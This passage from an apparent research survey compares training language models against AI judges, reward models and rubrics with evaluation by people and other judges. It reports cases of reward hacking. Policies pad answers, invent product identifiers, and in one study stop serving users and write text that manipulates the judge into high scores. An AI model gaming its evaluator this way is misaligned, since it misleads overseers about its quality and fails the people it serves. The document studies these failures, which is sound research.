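The most encouraging comparison is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2 Large. It then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy, and people graded the results.

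| Measure, graded by people | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the supervised model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the supervised model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows weren't statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked the two policies about equally. The supervised model scored 64% on harmlessness, so training on AI labels brought twice the improvement that training on human labels did. Both kinds of training made answers longer, but the gains remained after correcting for length.

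AI labels did much better here than in AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4's labels recovered only about half the gain from human labels. The narrower tasks may have helped, since a short summary leaves less room for differences in taste than a response to an open-ended request. The labelling method may also have helped. Lee and colleagues asked for each preference twice with the answers in opposite orders, averaged the results without adding noise, and kept the labeller's degree of confidence instead of forcing a choice.

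In a further experiment, a small PaLM 2 scored each answer during training, in place of a reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 74% of the time, and to those of a policy whose reward model had learned from an AI labeller of the same size 60% of the time. Some of the loss between an AI judge and human graders may therefore come from the reward model rather than the judge's preferences.

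Training with a good reward model doesn't guarantee a gain with human judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine good reward models to label answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a separate copy of that model by DPO for each reward model, with an otherwise identical recipe. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the results. The starting model scored 1178, the best trained model 1216, and the other eight between 1172 and 1209. On the site's scale, the best model's 38-point lead over the starting model means winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model, by margins small enough to be chance.

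Among these nine reward models, a higher place on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, went with a worse result among voters. Frick and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the later gain and how closely each reward model's ranking of 20 existing language models matched the human ranking. The best predictor was how often the reward model agreed with people on individual pairs. An evaluator can apparently put finished models in roughly the right order and still work poorly for training, perhaps because training depends on fine distinctions between answers from one model. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from nine reward models, one base model and one training method.

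### Has the gap narrowed?

AI judges have improved a lot since 2023, but some newer comparisons of human and AI labels can't show whether the gap has closed, because a language model does the final grading. For example, *RLTHF* (2025) reports that AI labels with human corrections on 6–7% of the data beat fully human labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, with human examples at an estimated $1.30 each and synthetic ones at one or two cents. Synthetic data won or tied at every budget up to $1,000. For helpfulness, $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result in two of three model families, but human data never did so for summaries. The final judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task,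 and it agreed with each of them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable check, but AlpacaFarm's pool passed a similar one. The synthetic data also had different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who chose the labels.

When people graded models trained on an AI reward in 2026, they mostly agreed with the AI judges that the models had improved. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning. Four LLM judges each preferred the trained policy in between 56.7% and 62.0% of comparisons. By majority vote, human annotators preferred it in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The human win rate is lower mostly because of the ties. Among comparisons with a winner, people chose the trained policy about 85% of the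 time, and the majority of the LLM judges chose it 83% of the time. The annotators weren't experts, and the sample was small.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for writing research reports, trained with rewards from a Qwen judge. In a blind test on 30 questions, people preferred its reports to those of a similar model, DR Tulu-8B, on all three criteria, most clearly on factual support. Because the test compared two trained systems, it doesn't measure how much the training itself added.

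The human results were more mixed in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which aimed to imitate real users' messages. People agreed with the LLM judge that training had made the messages more human-like, but they saw a smaller advantage over a rival training method than the judge did. On Reddit posts, their judgments showed no significant difference between the two methods. Guesses about which message is real can be checked in this task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as people in most conditions, so a gap between a judge and human graders isn't always the judge's mistake.

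Training against a weak judge can still make a model do worse with human judges. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of a conversation. Another copy of the same model scored each attempt on how similar it was to the real line and how much of the real line's information it covered. The scores rose throughout training. Two annotators chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 conversations. They picked the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time but never picked one from the judge-trained models, which had become wordy and over-accommodating. They picked lines from a model trained only to imitate the real dialogues 47.25% of the time.

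The gap seems to have narrowed for ordinary requests and capable judges. It is hard to say how far, because these experiments differ in task, judge and starting model, and offer no direct counterpart to AlpacaFarm's 6 points out of 11. Expert writing looks less promising. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each wrote sections of academic papers and judged them against the experts' originals. They preferred the model's version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on the pairing. The study assumes that the experts' text is better, which won't always be true. To correct the judge's preference, it proposed adjusting the judge's rubrics on a set of expert-written sections, after which the judge scored the human text higher on new papers too.

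## When do gains survive a change of judge, and when do they vanish?

Researchers check an LLM judge against another LLM judge more often than against people. Several teams did this in 2026 for policies trained on rubric scores or a judge's ratings. In some cases the improvement was about as large under the second judge as under the first. In others it shrank as training went on, or other judges ranked the untrained model higher.

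### Gains that a second judge confirmed

In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complicated instructions, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the training judge. Whenever two of the trained model's answers to a prompt looked equally good, the judge added a requirement to the prompt so that the answers would differ in quality again.

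*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent, also adapts the training to the policy. Its rubric writer reads the policy's answers to a prompt, writes criteria that distinguish them, and keeps learning as the policy improves. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer well and to predict the ratings GPT-5.4 would give its answers. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewrote vague questions as specific scenarios, which makes it easier to specify in a rubric what a good answer contains.

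The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are win rates. On HelpSteer2, the judge rates answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. PLawBench tests Chinese legal reasoning.

| Method and test | Judge | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicRubric, AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.5 | 67.1 | 28.6 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 22.7 | 67.1 | 44.4 |
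| DynamicRubric, Arena-Hard | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 3.6 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor, average of five instruction-following scores | GPT-5-mini | 49.1 | 52.0 | 2.8 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.1 | 55.1 | 3.0 |
| Self-evaluation, HelpSteer2 | GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 6.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 2.4 |
| QUBRIC, PLawBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 8.9 |
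| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1 | 41.3 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.4 is the only judge in the table that also supplied the training scores. Every gain kept its sign when the judge changed, but the sizes differed a lot.

On AlpacaEval, the DynamicRubric policy ended at 67.1% under both judges, but its gain was 16 points larger under GPT-4.1 because GPT-4.1 had rated the untrained model lower. On WildBench and WritingBench, the gains under the two judges were within two points of each other. Tencent also has some evidence from users of WeChat's search service, where a larger model trained with this method led to significantly more searches, more time spent and more positive reactions than the model it replaced. The company hasn't published the figures, and time spent is an ambiguous measure of answer quality.

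The policy in Kim and colleagues' study gained about three points under either judge. Both judges also graded four rival training methods and ranked all five in the same order, except that GPT-5-mini had two tied. The benchmarks may have made agreement easier because they check whether an answer meets explicit requirements, such as format or style, which leaves less room for taste than a request for advice.

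Zhang, Shan and colleagues found that the gain on HelpSteer2 was largest under the training judge, GPT-5.4. The gains under the two held-out judges were 60% and 40% as large, as one would expect if the policy had partly learned errors specific to GPT-5.4. But on the other three benchmarks, GPT-5.4 gave the smallest gains, at 0.4 to 0.7 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.3 under Claude and 1.5 to 2.7 under Gemini. These gains are small and come from one training run per condition, so they don't overturn the general expectation that gains shrink under a different judge, but the training judge evidently doesn't always give the largest gain. All three judges ranked the new method above a rival and the rival above the untrained model on all four benchmarks.

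### Three training judges, one final judge

*QUBRIC* directly tests whether the evaluators need to match. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained the same starting model three times on the same questions and rubrics, changing only the judge that applied the rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every trained model.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
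|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy that trained on its own final evaluator came last or tied for last on every test. The three trained policies are within two points of one another, so their order could be chance, but a large benefit from using the same evaluator for training and grading would have been visible. The team noticed that Sonnet rewarded longer answers during training, and that more of the resulting policy's answers ran into the length limit. This may have lowered that policy's scores.

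Changing the final judge made more difference than changing the training judge. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 during the project, and the team switched to Sonnet 4.6 for its later tests. The gain on PLawBench fell from 8.9 points to 4.2, although both judges come from the same family. The size of a gain therefore depends on the judge as well as the policy. Sonnet 4.6 gave much lower scores throughout, so the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that the policy improved only half as much.

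These confirmations deserve some caution because each method's inventors tested it themselves and chose the second judge. A paper whose main result disappeared under that judge would also have been harder to publish. The graders in all the tables were language models, which may share tastes that people don't have.

Small gains were less stable in the same experiments. For comparison, the *DynamicRubric* paper includes a policy trained on Nemotron-70B, a large reward model. On Arena-Hard, this policy gained 1.3 points under DeepSeek-V4-Flash and lost 0.4 under GPT-4.1. On AlpacaEval, it lost 3.3 points under DeepSeek and gained 0.3 under GPT-4.1. Disagreement between judges can easily reverse a one-point difference, even when it is too small to reverse a 30-point one.

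### A weak judge checked against a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI looked for failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one training run with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics and another with gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but only for evaluation.

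On the starting model's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose steeply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, its scores stayed close to the panel's.

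A gap between two scores doesn't reveal whether the policy's latest progress is real, because part of the gap may have existed from the start. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but had not marked as met 25 training steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

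exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose a policy gains credit for four criteria in an invented rubric about chest pain.

| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Panel judges who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a heart attack as a possible cause | 5 | 0 |
| Names two warning signs | 4 | 2 |
| Says when to call an ambulance | 3 | 3 |
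| Explains when aspirin is unsafe | 2 | 3 |

The rate is (3 + 2) / (5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 5/14, or 36%. The warning signs don't count against the policy, because one panel judge accepted them. If a majority were enough for rejection, the rate would be 9/14, or 64%, so requiring unanimity makes this a cautious measure.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy was learning to get credit for was something no panel judge would credit. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Using a larger policy didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate for policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

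The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Once a policy meets most of the criteria it can, deserved new credits become rare, so undeserved ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. But undeserved credit must also have been accumulating here, because GPT-4o-mini's total kept rising after the panel's levelled off.

HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided a separate check. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, keeping three quarters of its gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.316 by the end. So training with even the weak judge produced an improvement that carried over to another evaluator. GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not show that training had continued past the best stopping point.

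The two training judges differed far less in an ordinary accuracy test than in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their grades with those of medical and science experts on a fixed set of answers from older models, using a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, gpt-oss-120b scored 80 in both, and the panel members scored between 79 and 81. The larger gap in training makes sense if a policy keeps moving towards whatever its judge wrongly rewards.

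The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered the right topic but not the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three groups made up nearly the same share of each judge's errors. Language models sorted the errors, so the exact percentages matter less than this similarity, which suggests that the two judges share weaknesses.

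### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the three models on the panel to compare the trained policy with the untrained one without seeing the training rubric, and the panel's preference reversed. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78% when it did not.

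On scales from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained policy 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.0. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but the drop was smaller with the stronger training judge (1.0 points rather than 2.3 in medicine, and 0.3 rather than 1.7 in science).

The rubrics suggest an explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 43%, but fell from 52% to 50% on the second kind. In medicine, answers became nearly three times as long under the stronger judge and four times as long under the weaker one. They contained more factual claims, and more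 of those claims were wrong. A policy can gain points by adding relevant material, and it loses few points if some of it is false or tiresome to read.

Even without the rubric, the judges had instructions. The panel's prompt asked them to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they penalise exactly what the training had encouraged. No people graded the comparison, so it doesn't show which answers patients or doctors would prefer. It does show that whether three strong judges find a gain can depend on what the researcher asks them to look for.

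This also makes HealthBench less reassuring. Physicians wrote its rubrics, but 76% of the rubric weight rewards including something, so a policy that learns to include more can improve on HealthBench for the same reason it improved in training. In Gunjal and colleagues' earlier experiment, the physicians' rubrics and the training rubrics had different authors, but both may have rewarded including more.

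### Why a fixed bias can't explain the decline

Held-out judges might just be harsher than the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility by tracking both judges' scores over time. The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to separate benchmarks. Claude costs about 20 times as much per word, so the team used it only for these checks.

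In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy first improved under both judges. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. In science, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

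If one judge always scores answers higher than another by the same amount, both judges show the same gains and losses. For example, if GPT-4o-mini always gave 30 points more than Claude, a fall from 31 to 28 in Claude's gold score would appear as a fall from 61 to 58 in GPT-4o-mini's training score. The training score rose instead, so at least one judge's error must be changing as the answers change.

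The curves alone don't show which judge that is. If Claude disliked long answers more than people do, and the policy's answers kept growing, the gold score could fall without a matching loss of quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and examined the answers. Late in training, answers from the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini also erred almost entirely in one direction. It often credited criteria that Claude rejected, while the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria. Some of the decline may reflect Claude's preferences, but these answers suggest that the training judge was rewarding poor work.

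The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are still graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock heading that satisfies "well organised" then earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well on almost any selection of criteria. Yang and colleagues call this explanation a motivating intuition and haven't established the mechanism.

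| Gold score, 8-billion-parameter policy | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria kept scores 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science late in training, but it barely changed the peak in medicine and raised the peak in science by about 2 points. Both policies still declined. Dropout is therefore useful for a developer who can't tell when to stop. A developer with occasional access to the gold judge would gain more by stopping in time, since the science policy trained without dropout scored 10 points higher at its peak than the late average with dropout.

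The results were less regular for smaller models. With 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the criteria made no difference to the late medical score. Each condition had a single training run. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because dropping one leaves the other to reward the same behaviour. If two such criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

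### What separates the two groups

The simplest explanation is that gains transfer from strong training judges but not from weak ones. The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b is good evidence for this because the runs within each subject differed only in the judge. But a judge's strength depends on more than its size. In *QUBRIC*, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained as good a policy as a much larger judge or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, and Kim and colleagues got a gain that transferred from an 8-billion-parameter judge.

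Whether a judge tends to wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers may matter more than how large the judge is. Rejecting a good answer deprives the policy of some reward, but accepting a superficial imitation gives it an error to exploit. On the starting model's answers to Mahmoud and colleagues' science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted almost 20% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, while gpt-oss-120b wrongly accepted 5.5% and wrongly rejected 2.4%.

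Rubric wording affects those errors. Zhang, Feng and colleagues distinguish criteria that state the knowledge needed for grading from criteria that leave it to the judge. For example, a judge can apply "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" by looking for that statement, but must know the science to apply "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation". The researchers measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 using Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.72 on criteria that state the knowledge and 0.61 on those that don't. All four judges showed this difference, but its size is uncertain because only 59 criteria left the knowledge to the judge.

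Precise criteria can still leave out something important. When the same team trained a shopping assistant on rubrics written for each question, its average helpfulness score rose from 55 to 70, but the share of repeated recommendations rose from 3% to 13% and the share of invented product identifiers from 11% to 29%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults reduced these shares to 2% and 8% and lowered helpfulness by one point. A second judge that graded only helpfulness would have confirmed the original gain and missed the invented products.

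Even a completely reliable training evaluator can produce a gain that another evaluator reverses. One comparison policy in *QUBRIC* was trained with a program that checks formatting requirements. Its score on IFEval, which tests these requirements, rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 63.8. The program made no errors for the policy to exploit, so the drop reflects an ordinary mismatch between what the program and the Arena-Hard judge measure rather than reward hacking.

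The groups also differ in how long they trained, though they overlap. *QUBRIC*'s instruction-following policies trained for 60 steps. The policies that declined did so after about 200 steps, in runs of 450 or 600. But Kim and colleagues' policy trained for roughly 375 steps and still had a three-point gain under two held-out judges. Step counts also aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different batch sizes and learning rates.

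Whether a gain survives can also depend on when it is measured. If Mahmoud and colleagues had stopped at step 200 and had a second judge grade the result on HealthBench, their weak-judge policy would have looked like a success. Most of the confirming studies re-scored a policy at only one point in training, so they can't show whether its gain was still growing or already declining, and they offer little evidence of how another few hundred steps would change it.

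### Does a better judge make a better trainer?

*DynamicRubric* allows a small test of whether the most accurate evaluator trains the best policy, as it should if the judge's accuracy matters most. It reports how well several evaluators pick the better answer and how policies trained on them performed. The accuracy columns are percentages. The last two columns give win rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, where the untrained policy scored 38.5 and 9.0.

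| Training evaluator | JudgeBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Policy on AlpacaEval | Policy on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 66.0 | 85.2 | 35.2 | 10.3 |
| Skywork-27B | 52.1 | 67.7 | 50.6 | 15.3 |
| DynamicRubric writer, 8B | 57.4 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 21.0 |

Nemotron was the most accurate evaluator on both tests, but training against it produced the worst policy. Three evaluators are too few for a general rule, and the settings that suit one reward model may not suit another. Still, the result fits the earlier experiment by Frick and colleagues, in which reward models that ranked higher on a standard test didn't tend to produce better policies.

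The paper's explanation is that a training evaluator has to distinguish between the answers the policy currently produces. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from an answer scoring 0.6 to one scoring 0.8, the average score rises by 0.02. If both answers score 0.7, moving probability between them doesn't change the average, so the policy learns nothing from the comparison. An evaluator may do well on a benchmark where the answers differ clearly but still give almost identical scores to two answers from the same policy.

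But a rubric can separate answers by something unrelated to quality, such as whether they contain an even number of words. The DynamicRubric writer therefore also learned from answers with known rankings. Removing this training lowered the evaluator's average accuracy over six tests from 58.1% to 56.9%, and removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. These results don't show how much each part contributed to the policy's gains.

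Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a weak guide to whether a judge will work well for training. GPT-4o-mini's large, consistent errors were enough to spoil long training runs. But a judge that avoids such errors may still miss the differences a policy could learn from.

### The same problem in machine translation

Translation researchers found the same problem in automatic metrics. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, a system writes many candidate translations and chooses the one that a metric scores highest on average, using the other candidates as references. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that the metric used to choose translations overrated them compared with human ratings, and so did other neural metrics. Choosing with several metrics together produced translations that people rated more highly. *Adding Chocolate to Mint*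 (Pombal and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem *metric interference* and questions the common practice of tuning a system on one metric and reporting a related one. Because the neural metrics shared a bias, a second one would have partly confirmed the inflated scores, and LLM judges could mislead in the same way.

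## Does training the reward model on the final evaluator's own judgments solve the problem?

Training the reward model on the final evaluator's judgments didn't prevent reward hacking in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but their reward models produced only a score. Newer judges can write out their reasoning before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether this reasoning makes a judge trained on the final evaluator's judgments safe to train against.

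Their experiment had four steps:

1. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, read answers that various language models had written to general requests. It reasoned about each one and gave it a whole-number score from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some judges learned to give only the score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters because of the cost, learned to write the gold judge's reasoning first.
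3. Each finished judge then trained policies by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B.
4. The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 requests that they hadn't seen in training.

The reasoning judges also had a round of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81. A prediction one point off received 0.99, and one five points off received 0.69. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output properly, and the share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

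### High agreement, opposite results

The score-only judges all failed. Most policies trained against them reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with that judge, and none of them prevented the decline either.

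Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept scoring higher with the gold judge, improving slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge declined, though less severely than those trained with the score-only judge of the same size.

Before training any policies, the team measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 other answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

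| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from scores alone | 86.0 | fell |
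| 8B, copied reasoning of medium length | 86.0 | mixed |
| 8B, copied reasoning of short length | 79.9 | fell |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the gold judge gave high ratings only to policies trained with the smaller one. Giving the large judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement to the highest in the table, but the policies trained with it still declined.

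Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason with only the gold scores as feedback matched the successful 4-billion-parameter judge on the agreement test but failed when used for training. A Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no fine-tuning brought little improvement. The judges had to learn from the gold judge's reasoning, and longer reasoning worked better. The best version averaged 982 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short one.

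The policies probably left the range of the judges' training data, while the agreement test stayed within it. Gao and colleagues gave the same explanation for their reward models. Outside that range, a judge that has learned only which scores go with familiar answers has little to guide it, but one that has learned how the gold judge reaches a score may continue to agree with it. The copied reasoning also contains information that a verdict alone leaves out. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved applies to any method of learning from preference comparisons alone, so it doesn't cover a judge that also sees the reasons.

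Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with judges that compare two answers. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs when it used reasoning and 90.0% when it did not. Only training against the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold judge rated highly. Training with comparisons took about six times as long, so the team tried it on a smaller scale.

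### What the successful policy had learned

The team read roughly 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy had stopped doing what users asked and was producing text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The gold judge's instructions already told it to give a very low score to any answer written to manipulate it, and several rewrites of those instructions didn't help. The results above therefore don't show that a close enough copy of the final evaluator solves the problem.

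The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The benchmark also used different prompts, and its judge compared two answers instead of scoring one. The scores below are style-adjusted win rates, in per cent, against reference answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and from o3-mini for the hard prompts.

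| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 8B comparison judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |

By these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 nearly matched o3, one of OpenAI's best models in 2025. The policy trained with the comparison judge also got its scores by misleading the judge. Without the adjustment for style, the policy won 99.2% of the creative comparisons and 97.2% of the hard ones.

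Training the judge on the final evaluator's judgments can solve the mismatch between them, but it can't correct the final evaluator's mistakes. A judge that copies the evaluator more closely is likely to copy more of those mistakes too. In the earlier example with two judges, selecting answers with the final evaluator raised the reported gain without improving quality. Here the reported gain was very large even though the answers were useless to the person who asked.

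The result also limits what a held-out judge can establish. If a gain disappears under a second evaluator, either one of the evaluators is wrong about the answers or the two apply different criteria, and the researcher knows to look more closely. If the gain survives, the answers may be better, or both judges may have the same weakness. Suppose that half of 100 reported gains are real, and that a second judge confirms 45 of the 50 real ones. If it also confirms 5 of the 50 false ones, 90% of the confirmed gains are real. If it shares the training judge's weaknesses and confirms 30 of the false ones, only 60% are, even though it recognises real gains equally well in both cases.

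It is unclear how common this outcome is. The study used one gold judge, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company, so we can't tell whether judges from other developers would make the same mistake. The two policies that started from Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, which the team attributes to the difference in starting model. No people graded the answers in the main results, although an answer that ignores the request is clearly bad without human grading. The sharp rise in gold scores came late, so a shorter run would have missed it.

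### A second experiment with the opposite ranking

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar experiment on creative writing, in which score-only judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges. The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. It chose correctly in about 79% of other pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from its verdicts on roughly 21,800 further pairs. These judges compared pairs of new stories written by the policy, which was trained on their choices with DPO.

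At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating from the gold judge. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, that policy peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge was the same Qwen3 model before fine-tuning.

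In both studies, accuracy on a fixed set didn't identify the better training judge. The results differ on whether reasoning helps, possibly because of how the reasoning judges were trained. The gold judge in the story experiment gave verdicts without reasoning, so there was no reasoning to copy. Raychev and colleagues rewarded their reasoning judges for reaching the right verdict, whatever their reasoning. The judges in the Meta and Yale experiment that learned from scores alone were trained in much the same way, and they failed too.

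Other differences could also matter. The story experiment used a different task and training algorithm, and its main results stop at about 460 steps, well before the late rise in the other study. Raychev and colleagues point out that their gold judge learned from votes on human-written stories, so its ratings of machine-written stories may not reflect what readers would like. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

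### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell apart judges that look equally accurate. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model built for judging, scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The team then used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. Both judges' scores rose steadily during training, but performance on outside tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

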